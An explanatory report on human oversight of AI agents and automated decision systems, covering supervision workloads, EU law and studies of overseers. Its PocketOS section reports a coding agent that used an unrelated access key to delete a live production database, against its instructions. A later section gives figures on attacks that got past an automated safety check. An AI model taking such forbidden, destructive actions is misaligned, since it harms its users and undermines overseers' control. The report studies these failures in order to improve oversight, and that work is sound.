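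Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The correlation was a moderate 0.34, and the survey cannot show which came first. These developers were also somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand. Half of all respondents said they sometimes did this because rewriting the code would take too long, and 46% worried about being held responsible for such code.

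In the demand-control model, these developers are better placed than the hospital doctors who receive alerts, because the developers can change the rules that produce the interruptions. They may have less say over how much work they hand to the agents. One developer complained that the agent created more work than it saved, but said "we are very pressured to use it".

There seems to be no dedicated survey of people who supervise several agents at once, and no published figure for how many agents one person can handle. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 91% used at least two different agents, but not necessarily at the same time.

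The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each agent works before it needs attention and how long the supervisor then takes to deal with it. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes before it stops with a question or a finished piece of work, and the supervisor needs five minutes to deal with it. Each agent then needs five minutes of attention in every 25, so one person can keep five agents busy and has no time left for anything else. If the agents produce larger changes that take ten minutes to check, the limit falls to three. If the supervisor spends only two minutes on each check, it rises to eleven.

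These figures are the best case, because they assume that agents never need help at once and that a person can switch between them instantly. They also show why the number of agents per employee is a poor target. A manager who sees someone running eleven agents cannot tell whether the agents are reliable or the checks are hasty. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as part of the work and leave enough time for it.

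### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicles for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

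To do so, it used an access key from a file unrelated to the task. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the backups disappeared with the data. Crane watched it happen in nine seconds, according to Aquino (2026) in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article published by IBM.

The next day, a Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. At first he could restore only a three-month-old copy of the data. Railway later recovered the missing data from its own systems.

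The agent deleted the database without any single person having given it permission. Several organisations had each set a rule that made the deletion possible or failed to prevent it.

| Who | What they had set |
|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Left a powerful access key where the agent could read it, and wrote project rules that should have ruled out destructive actions |
| Cursor, the agent's maker | Gave the model instructions against destructive commands, and advertised further protections |
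| Railway, the host | Issued a key with access to the whole account, carried out deletions requested by software at once, and made the backups vanish along with the data |

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. He had created the key to manage web addresses and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He also says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that keys limited to one project or environment already existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a key gave it more access than the work required.

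Railway and Crane may both be right. The limits Railway describes for such keys control which part of an account a key can open, while Crane wanted limits on which actions it allows. A key restricted to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from live data. But with a key that opened the live environment to manage web addresses, the agent might still have been able to delete the database.

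Railway's rule on deletion probably mattered most. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, so the customer could change their mind. Deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both, and Tom's Hardware reads the company's account as an admission of some responsibility. A delay works whether the mistake comes from an agent, a tired employee or a faulty script, and nobody has to notice it within nine seconds.

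PocketOS was partly to blame because it kept a key whose permissions it did not fully understand in a file the agent could open, and stored all its recent backups with one supplier. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. If it did not ask, the written instructions were the only restraint on the PocketOS side.

After the deletion, the agent produced a statement listing the safety rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. The statement is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. It does suggest that the model had the instructions and broke them anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that access keys and the systems that carry out deletions must enforce the rules.

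### Better tools for people, or fewer decisions for them

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that companies rely on users to keep AI agents safe without giving them the means to do so. They say effective oversight requires knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a clear view of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. Builders tend to provide for intervention, through pause buttons and approval requests, because these are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without such an account, users may not be able to tell when to pause the agent, which makes the button of little help.

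In one example, researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, and a user checking their work would have had to read a log of 7,230 words.

In another example, a biology laboratory testing agents had one compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answers fell within the accepted range. The scientists found only by examining its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, whose average speed happened to be similar.

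Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to show the few signs that matter for a task instead of everything the system records. They want employers to provide time, training and authority for oversight. Their evidence comes mainly from fieldwork, so it shows how oversight can fail but doesn't measure how much their proposed tools would help. It also overlaps with the interview study, because Samir Passi worked on both.

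Anthropic tries to reduce approval fatigue by asking people less often. In its "auto mode", a separate model checks each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%, of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943, with human approval adding about half a percentage point.

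Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, tested the check with attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

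Anthropic is promoting its own product with these results, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment. Even so, better-motivated testers would be unlikely to close the gap between 89% and 13.6%. The automated check is very probably better than people at recognising dangerous commands hour after hour.

A check for destructive actions would not have caught the mistake with the flies, however, because the agent did nothing dangerous and broke no permission. Someone had to know that the laboratory averages each fly separately and be able to see that the agent had not. Automated checks can take over much of the approving, but judging whether the agent did the right job in the right way still requires the readable records that Passi and Singh ask for.

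People seem more willing to do this second kind of work. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, presumably because a plan gives them a real choice. *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the larger Claude Code data.

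An automated check also moves part of the rule owner's job to the vendor. Anthropic writes most of the rules for auto mode, though users and their employers can add bans. Somebody still has to find out what the check misses, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Employees who have got used to not being asked for approval may be least prepared to review those changes.

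### Calling the agent an employee

Some companies give an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how carefully managers check the agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its charts.

In the experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained deliberate errors. Some were told that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others were told that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in each case.

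Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. The researchers did find differences among managers whose organisations already had agents on the chart:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
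| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The "AI employee" label lowered accuracy by about 16% in this group. Accuracy here combines how many errors managers caught with how many of their corrections were justified. The extra requests for review were partly sensible, even though they look like passing the work to someone else, because the experiment rewarded managers for requesting review when they had missed most of the errors.

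The human Alex did not have the same effect, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers feel they are supervising someone else's work, although nobody can discipline or dismiss the AI. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

The finding calls for caution because it may rest on a small sample. If managers with agents on the chart made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, only about 60 of them were assigned to each label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to employers, so firms that put agents on a chart may differ in other ways, though differences in size, industry and AI use did not explain the pattern. Summaries have made the result sound more general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), published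 by the consulting firm where three of the researchers work, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the original study found no average effect.

A firm gains little from calling an AI agent an employee, and the label may blur responsibility. Researcher Matthew Kropp told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Emma Wiles recommends that each agent have a named owner who answers for what it does wrong. Holding the owner responsible is fair only if they can also change the agent's permissions.

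### Who should own an agent

How much an AI agent may do without approval now often depends on who is using it. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work only 2%. Two people on the same team may therefore do the same risky job under quite different rules. The researchers recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval and who checks the results.

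The team's manager is an obvious choice to lead this, because the manager sets deadlines and can give people time to review. But a manager may not know which access keys have been left on the team's computers, or what those keys open.

A specialist in the work is better at judging an agent's results. James Cook of IBM gives Aquino the example of an agent that answers an employee's question about parental leave, calculates their entitlement, suggests a plan and files the request. If the agent gets the policy wrong, responsibility could lie with human resources, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process, and Cook says the company must specify which. An expert in leave policy would spot the mistake soonest, but may have no way to change the agent.

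A central platform group, which runs the tools that other teams use, can set limits for everyone, issue narrow access keys, keep logs and forbid certain actions outright. Garner Health, an American company, used central settings to give all 550 employees auto mode by default. The weakness of such a group is that it is far from the work, as at DEC. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who had to ask another team to connect the agent. The developer believed that team had chosen the model, and just received "the end-user impact".

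There seem to be no published figures on how common each arrangement is or which leads to fewer accidents. A sensible division would put the central group in charge of the access keys, the outright bans and the logs, since one mistake with any of these can affect the whole company. Teams would decide which tasks to delegate and how often the agent checks in, and specialists would judge samples of the finished work.

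People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes how many firms have instead begun at the top, by setting up oversight committees, writing policies and naming an executive for "AI governance". An executive may answer for agents in general without knowing that a forgotten access key can be used to delete a database. Passi and Singh recommend that an organisation specify who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or have it repeat a task. When an employee with these powers leaves, someone else has to take them over, along with the agent's access keys.

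## What European law requires of the person who oversees

Most companies can decide what an overseer may do and how many colleagues share the work, but two European Union laws limit that freedom. The AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, sets duties for "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and for "deployers", which use them. The Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise people's work through an app. Both laws partly define the overseer's job by specifying powers and qualifications that overseers must have.

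The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software for choosing job applicants, managing workers or judging who should get a loan, as well as AI in certain products such as machinery and lifts. A rule that holds supplier payments above 5,000 euros would almost certainly not count as high-risk. Software that assigns deliveries to couriers can fall under both laws.

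### What the provider must make possible

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
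- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The vendor of software that ranks job applicants might show which parts of a CV lowered someone's rank, let a recruiter move that person up, and warn that the ranking is unreliable for people with foreign qualifications.

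The Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is harder to inspect than a stop button, because awareness is a state of the overseer's mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how hard the requirement is to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases the overseer must finish in an hour. Awareness also may not help much. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who knew of security or privacy problems with AI agents were more likely than the others to approve actions without close review.

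Explanations do not guarantee that people interpret a system's output correctly either. *TechDispatch #2/2025* is a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. The clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

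Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a camera image. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. These two people are gates in Baum and Laux's sense. For other systems, Article 14 requires someone who can intervene, but that person does not have to approve every output.

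Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Read literally, Article 22 requires only that a person take part in the decision, so even someone who approves decisions carelessly would satisfy it. Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective, so Baum and Laux think it may protect people better.

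### What the employer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, which is usually the overseer's employer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

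Article 26 does not explain what counts as necessary. The EDPS paper is advice rather than law, but it describes the person and the working conditions in more detail. An overseer of software that reads MRI scans or scores mortgage applicants may need to know radiology or finance to notice a mistake. Training should cover how the system works, examples of its failures, the tools for regaining control and which kind of error matters more. A customer is annoyed when a bank wrongly blocks a payment, but a patient may die if a hospital misses a breast cancer. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

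An overseer's authority to override a system depends on what happens to those who use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree with the software. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A provider could have supplied every control in Article 14 without changing any of these conditions.

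The EDPS takes support to include time for proper review, a stable contract and fair pay. Large social media companies often leave content moderation to subcontractors, whose employees have seconds to judge violent images and often get no counselling.

The EDPS also wants overseers who actively try to prevent unfair and harmful decisions, but it recognises that employers shape overseers' intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and more conscientious recruits would have faced the same targets.

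Companies do not have to meet either article yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and lending, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI embedded in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the sentence on competence, training, authority and support, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the amended text.

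### Protection for people who override the software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives overseers a protection that Articles 14 and 26 lack. Its Article 10 has four main requirements:

- The platform must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about workers and evaluate their effects.
- These staff must have the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override the software.
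- The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how the decisions affect workers, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account, so the software cannot do either without the overseer. For other decisions, such as who gets which delivery, the software can act unless somebody intervenes.

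Wrong suspensions seem to be common, at least in the United States. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. So up to a sixth of respondents had lost access to work over an accusation that did not hold up.

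An overseer who reinstates such workers may slow the business down, and a manager could easily treat that as poor performance. The ban on dismissal makes it harder to punish the overseer for it. But a platform can still dismiss overseers for other reasons, such as reviewing too few cases an hour, and an overseer who thought the stated reason was a pretext might have to persuade a court.

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for member states to pass them for this directive was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's count. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli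 had counted only three countries, the same list without Lithuania, and found that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to put the directive into law "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Laws passed late may also be weak. Unions have warned that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026).

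The delay affects overseers because employees generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. An overseer at a German delivery company therefore has to rely on ordinary employment law. Other laws still apply to platforms in the meantime. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

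### Caseloads, rule changes and personal liability

Neither law limits the number of cases one person may handle. Suppose a delivery company's software proposes 300 account suspensions a day, and a fair review, including the courier's side, takes ten minutes. That is 50 hours of work a day, which requires nine reviewers with six usable hours each. A company with three reviewers could give each case 3.6 minutes and still claim to have enough staff. A court or labour inspector would have to judge that claim without a figure in the directive. Article 26 is even vaguer, since it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. In the SMART model's terms, the two laws support mastery and some autonomy but do much less to keep the job tolerable.

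The laws are also clearer about single decisions than about rules. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. An overseer with only the powers listed in Article 14 could have restored access for individual riders or stopped the system for everyone. Article 14 does not mention the intermediate option of changing the rule to excuse illness. Under Article 26, a deployer that discovers a risk must report it and suspend the system, but nobody in particular has to repair the rule.

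The directive comes closer to requiring repairs. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if appropriate by modifying the system or ceasing to use it. The platform must also consult workers' representatives before changing its systems, but it does not need their approval. The directive does not name a rule owner. A platform could therefore comply even if the staff who see wrong suspensions every day have no access to the threshold that causes them. The next compulsory evaluation may be two years away.

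A body that advises on the rules may be just as powerless. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Articles 10, 14 and 26 place their duties on companies, or on governments that must impose them on companies. Whether an overseer is personally liable for harm depends mostly on national law, not on these articles. The directive protects the overseer against action by an employer, so it would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, whom a public prosecutor charged after the crash in Tempe.

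Compliance could even make an overseer easier to blame. An employer that documents someone's training, authority and access to information has gathered evidence of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. Unless the employer also records the caseload, the overseer will look like a well-equipped person who simply failed. In advice that does not bind courts, the EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If someone misses a critical alert, it wants investigators to ask why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts and whether the procedures were adequate.

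### Green's objection

All these requirements depend on people being able to do the job if they have suitable tools and conditions. In a 2022 article on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people mostly cannot do it. They rely on software too much in some cases and too little in others, and they are poor at judging how accurate its predictions are.

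Green's larger complaint is that the requirement gives flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. A government that promises to have an official check every decision can defend software it could not justify on its own merits. If the official can't detect the errors, the promise protects the government more than the public. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm in the first place and to support its oversight plan with evidence, from experiments if necessary.

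The EDPS shares much of this concern. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in some cases recommended unsuitable or unsafe cancer treatments. The providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS concludes that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should not be used even with human oversight.

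Green's objection is strongest against a law that requires a human check and little else. The AI Act sets other requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. Much of Green's evidence concerns people judging a system's outputs, which is only part of what overseers can do. DEC's plant supervisors and Vanderbilt's volunteers found real faults in rules when they had relevant experience and someone acted on what they reported. Still, Articles 14 and 26 do not require a company to test whether its overseers catch errors, so it can present them as a safeguard without knowing whether they are effective.

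### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, gives Green some support. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), which the EDPS summarises, reports field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants received AI recommendations and others did not. Only one of the two AI systems used was designed to mitigate bias.

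Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair system more often than the unfair one, though effective overseers should have done so. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were explicit or implied.

This comparison is better evidence than a high approval rate alone because the two systems differed in the fairness of their advice. The EDPS summary does not report how often the overseers followed either system, so it does not show how much discrimination they failed to stop.

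Even if discrimination fell measurably, that would not prove that overseers had noticed it. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for interviews, and recruiters reverse one in five recommendations at random.

| | Men invited | Women invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair system's recommendations | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After random reversals | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| Fair system's recommendations | 50 | 50 | 0 |
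| After random reversals | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The recruiters have cut the unfair system's gap from 20 to 12 without recognising any unfairness, because reversing recommendations at random moves each group towards an even split between acceptance and rejection. They have also turned down recommended candidates for no reason. An inspector who saw only the smaller gap might conclude that the oversight was working.

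Discrimination is particularly hard to see one case at a time. A recruiter who sees the software reject a well-qualified woman cannot tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same CV. Someone who compares 200 results has a much better chance of detecting discrimination, but this systemic oversight, which Gaube and colleagues describe, requires access to the records as well as an override button.

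### Laux's answer: build distrust into the role

Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and proposes to design their role on that assumption. He takes the idea of "institutionalised distrust" from democratic theory. Democracies have courts and fixed terms of office because officials may fail or abuse their power, and citizens have better reason to trust a government that is subject to such checks. The EDPS lists the six principles that Laux derives from this for AI:

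- **Justification:** an organisation explains in detail why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors and review panels rotate or serve limited terms, so that they do not grow too close to the companies they examine.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies take part in supervision.
- **Limited competence:** each supervising body has a narrow remit, which keeps any one of them from monopolising decisions.
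- **Accountability:** people can challenge institutions in court.
- **Transparency:** the organisation discloses whether its oversight is genuine, whether it relies on AI and how it performed in tests.

Justification and transparency address Green's demand for evidence. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is already a form of collective decision-making. If each person misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if the same blurred image misleads them both, or the second person defers to the first, the figure can approach 30%. The EDPS points out that people who judge in parallel, without knowing each other's decision, are less likely to influence one another.

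Rotation reduces the risk of capture but wastes experience. DEC's maintainers needed about a year to learn R1, so an auditor of a similarly complex system might have to leave soon after becoming useful. More checks can also make an overseer's job worse, because a reviewer whose every decision goes to a second reviewer has less autonomy and may feel less responsible for the result.

Laux's principles mostly guard against failures by overseers and the bodies that supervise them, while the directive's ban on dismissal protects overseers from their employer. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that companies need both kinds of protection, and that these may still not be enough. Participants favoured the company's interests even when these were only implied, and protection from dismissal makes little difference to an overseer who already shares the employer's priorities. The EDPS warns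 that institutionalised distrust might also fail where an organisation's norms are biased. A second reviewer who has absorbed the same norms will probably agree with the first. Workers' representatives, who take part in evaluations under the directive, have more reason to disagree. Laux says that his principles cannot make AI free of risk, and offers them as a framework for local arrangements.

### How to test whether oversight works

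Once the AI Act's duties apply, authorities will have to judge whether a company's oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum have written a paper on the complexities of testing this. Baum and Laux, who cite this paper, explain that there is no objective standard for "safe enough", and that the effectiveness of oversight depends on how the technology, the person and the setting interact.

An inspector can fairly easily check for training records, a written procedure and a working override. Poland's employment offices could have shown an inspector that their advisers were entitled to override the software, but the inspector would have learned little about how often managers let them.

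Measuring results is more informative but harder. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) includes indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. It also recommends reassessing oversight arrangements after every system update, because a change in the system's logic can make the overseers' earlier training obsolete.

An override rate means little by itself. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If such a system is right 98% of the time, officers who override 5% of its assessments override it too often. If it is right only 80% of the time, overriding 5% leaves at least three-quarters of its errors uncorrected.

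Measuring how many errors an overseer catches requires knowing where the errors are. One method from security screening, Threat Image Projection, inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells operators whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep operators alert, but it also produces a score. If an employer plants 50 errors and an overseer finds 40, the detection rate is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Neither law sets a pass mark, so a company would not know whether either rate was good enough.

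Planting errors works well for testing whether overseers catch mistakes that are visible in a single case, such as a weapon in a suitcase. It works less well for discrimination, which may appear only when someone compares many decisions. Test conditions also matter. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers refused dangerous commands much less often late in a session than at the start. A provider that tested its product on rested volunteers for half an hour would therefore overestimate how well people oversee it during a full shift. The deployer would have to repeat the test with its own staff at their normal caseload, and again whenever it changed the software or cut the team.

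## Tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months

An employer can give overseers all the training and authority the AI Act requires and still leave them with a dull job in which nobody acts on their reports. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany and several partner institutions have therefore studied how people experience oversight work. In the first of two linked studies, experienced graders checked an AI's marking for 20 minutes. In the second, eight tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students for three months.

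### Fifteen seconds per answer

For the first study, Faas and colleagues recruited twelve people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, and put them in groups of three. Participants imagined they were tutors at a university whose exam rules required a human to check the software's grading. They received 82 student answers, the points a language model had awarded, and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

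One programming question asked which starting numbers would make a short function eventually stop. The number had to be at least 5 and odd. One student wrote only that it had to be at least 5, and the software awarded zero points out of two. Fifteen seconds is very little time to read such an answer, compare it with the solution and decide whether it deserves partial credit.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the software's. All four groups later judged this inefficient. One participant blamed the layout of the answers, which had brought back old grading habits. On reflection, the groups suggested checking only some of the answers, in one of three ways:

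- look for undeserved points, starting with answers the software might misjudge, such as unusual ones or those with zero or full marks
- look for students who had failed because the software was too strict
- check whatever was quickest or most fun

These choices affected how participants felt. One, who looked for undeserved full marks, felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group tried to save students from failing unfairly and had a better experience. The two approaches also catch opposite errors, so a university that doesn't specify which error matters more leaves each overseer to decide.

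Several participants reported feeling useless, bored or tired. The written instructions may have influenced these reports, because they warned participants that such work can be "very tiring, frustrating, and hard" and that people cannot make AI systems more accurate. The researchers also asked participants to try out approaches rather than do the task as well as possible, and did not report how many grading errors anyone found.

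### Four needs and twelve considerations

In a second session, each group built a paper model of a better screen for the job. The researchers identified four needs from the discussions and models. Participants wanted to understand their role, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions, to make a meaningful contribution, and to have contact with others.

Some groups met these needs by removing controls. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, and one separated finding errors from fixing them, so that overseers would not slip back into grading. Another idea was a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers with other tutors, and one group added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

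Faas and colleagues combined these results with the SMART model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designers:

| Characteristic | What to consider | Example for the grading task |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | A mix of exercises, answer lengths and types of mistake |
| Stimulating | Meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to failing |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
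| Mastery | Understanding of the overseer's role | A button to change a grade, but none to accept it |
| Mastery | Feedback | Statistics that show the effect of a correction on all grades |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to work | A place to save answers for later |
| Autonomous | Choice of how to work | Tools for sorting and grouping answers |
| Relational | Contact with other overseers | A way to share interesting answers |
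| Relational | Contact with the people affected | Encouraging comments for students |
| Relational | Relationship with the AI | A human-like AI with which to discuss grades |
| Tolerable | Manageable workload | Figures that show where checking is most useful |
| Tolerable | Clear division of work with the AI | A request for the AI to grade again, so the overseer doesn't have to |

The researchers present these as points to think about, because they can conflict. Writing comments to students creates contact but takes time. Greater freedom can make the overseer's role less clear, and a friendly AI colleague may make people less critical of its grades.

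The study does not show that these twelve considerations are the right ones. The researchers organised them under SMART's five headings, so their good fit with the model is weak evidence for it. The researchers also did not build and test the screens, though the working software in the second study included some of the ideas.

### Five conversations a week

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course. Its 159 students could discuss their weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant (ALA). Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down how ALA should have behaved. This oversight was asynchronous because tutors reviewed ALA's answers after students had received them.

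The minimum came to 40 reviews a week for the whole team, or 480 over twelve weeks. Students had 2,493 interactions with ALA, so the required reviews covered about a fifth of them at most.

One researcher took notes at the tutors' twelve weekly meetings with the teaching assistants but did not take part. The researchers also held one-hour workshops after weeks 6 and 12, in which tutors wrote down their experiences and then worked in groups of four to sort them. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires, the first before they had seen the oversight task. None of the researchers helped run the course, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain.

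Tutors had little trouble with two of the five SMART characteristics. They had enough autonomy because they could choose which conversations to review and how to judge them. Most also found the workload manageable, although one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

The work soon became repetitive. Six tutors raised this in the first workshop and all eight in the second, calling the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". But the questionnaires showed no clear difference in stimulation between oversight and the rest of the tutoring job. The stimulation questions were about whether the work required thought, varied skills and solving problems with no obvious answer. Judging conversations may require all of these and still become tedious with repetition.

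The tutors also didn't know what they were aiming for. A good hint helps a stuck student without giving away the answer, but nobody had specified how much ALA should reveal. Tutors compared giving feedback to giving an opinion. One tutor found a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another.

The most common complaint in the first workshop, made by seven of the eight tutors, was that they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. They had correctly sensed that nothing was happening. The feedback had not yet changed ALA, so there was no effect for a screen to show. The lecturer wanted to establish that the feedback was good before letting it affect what students saw.

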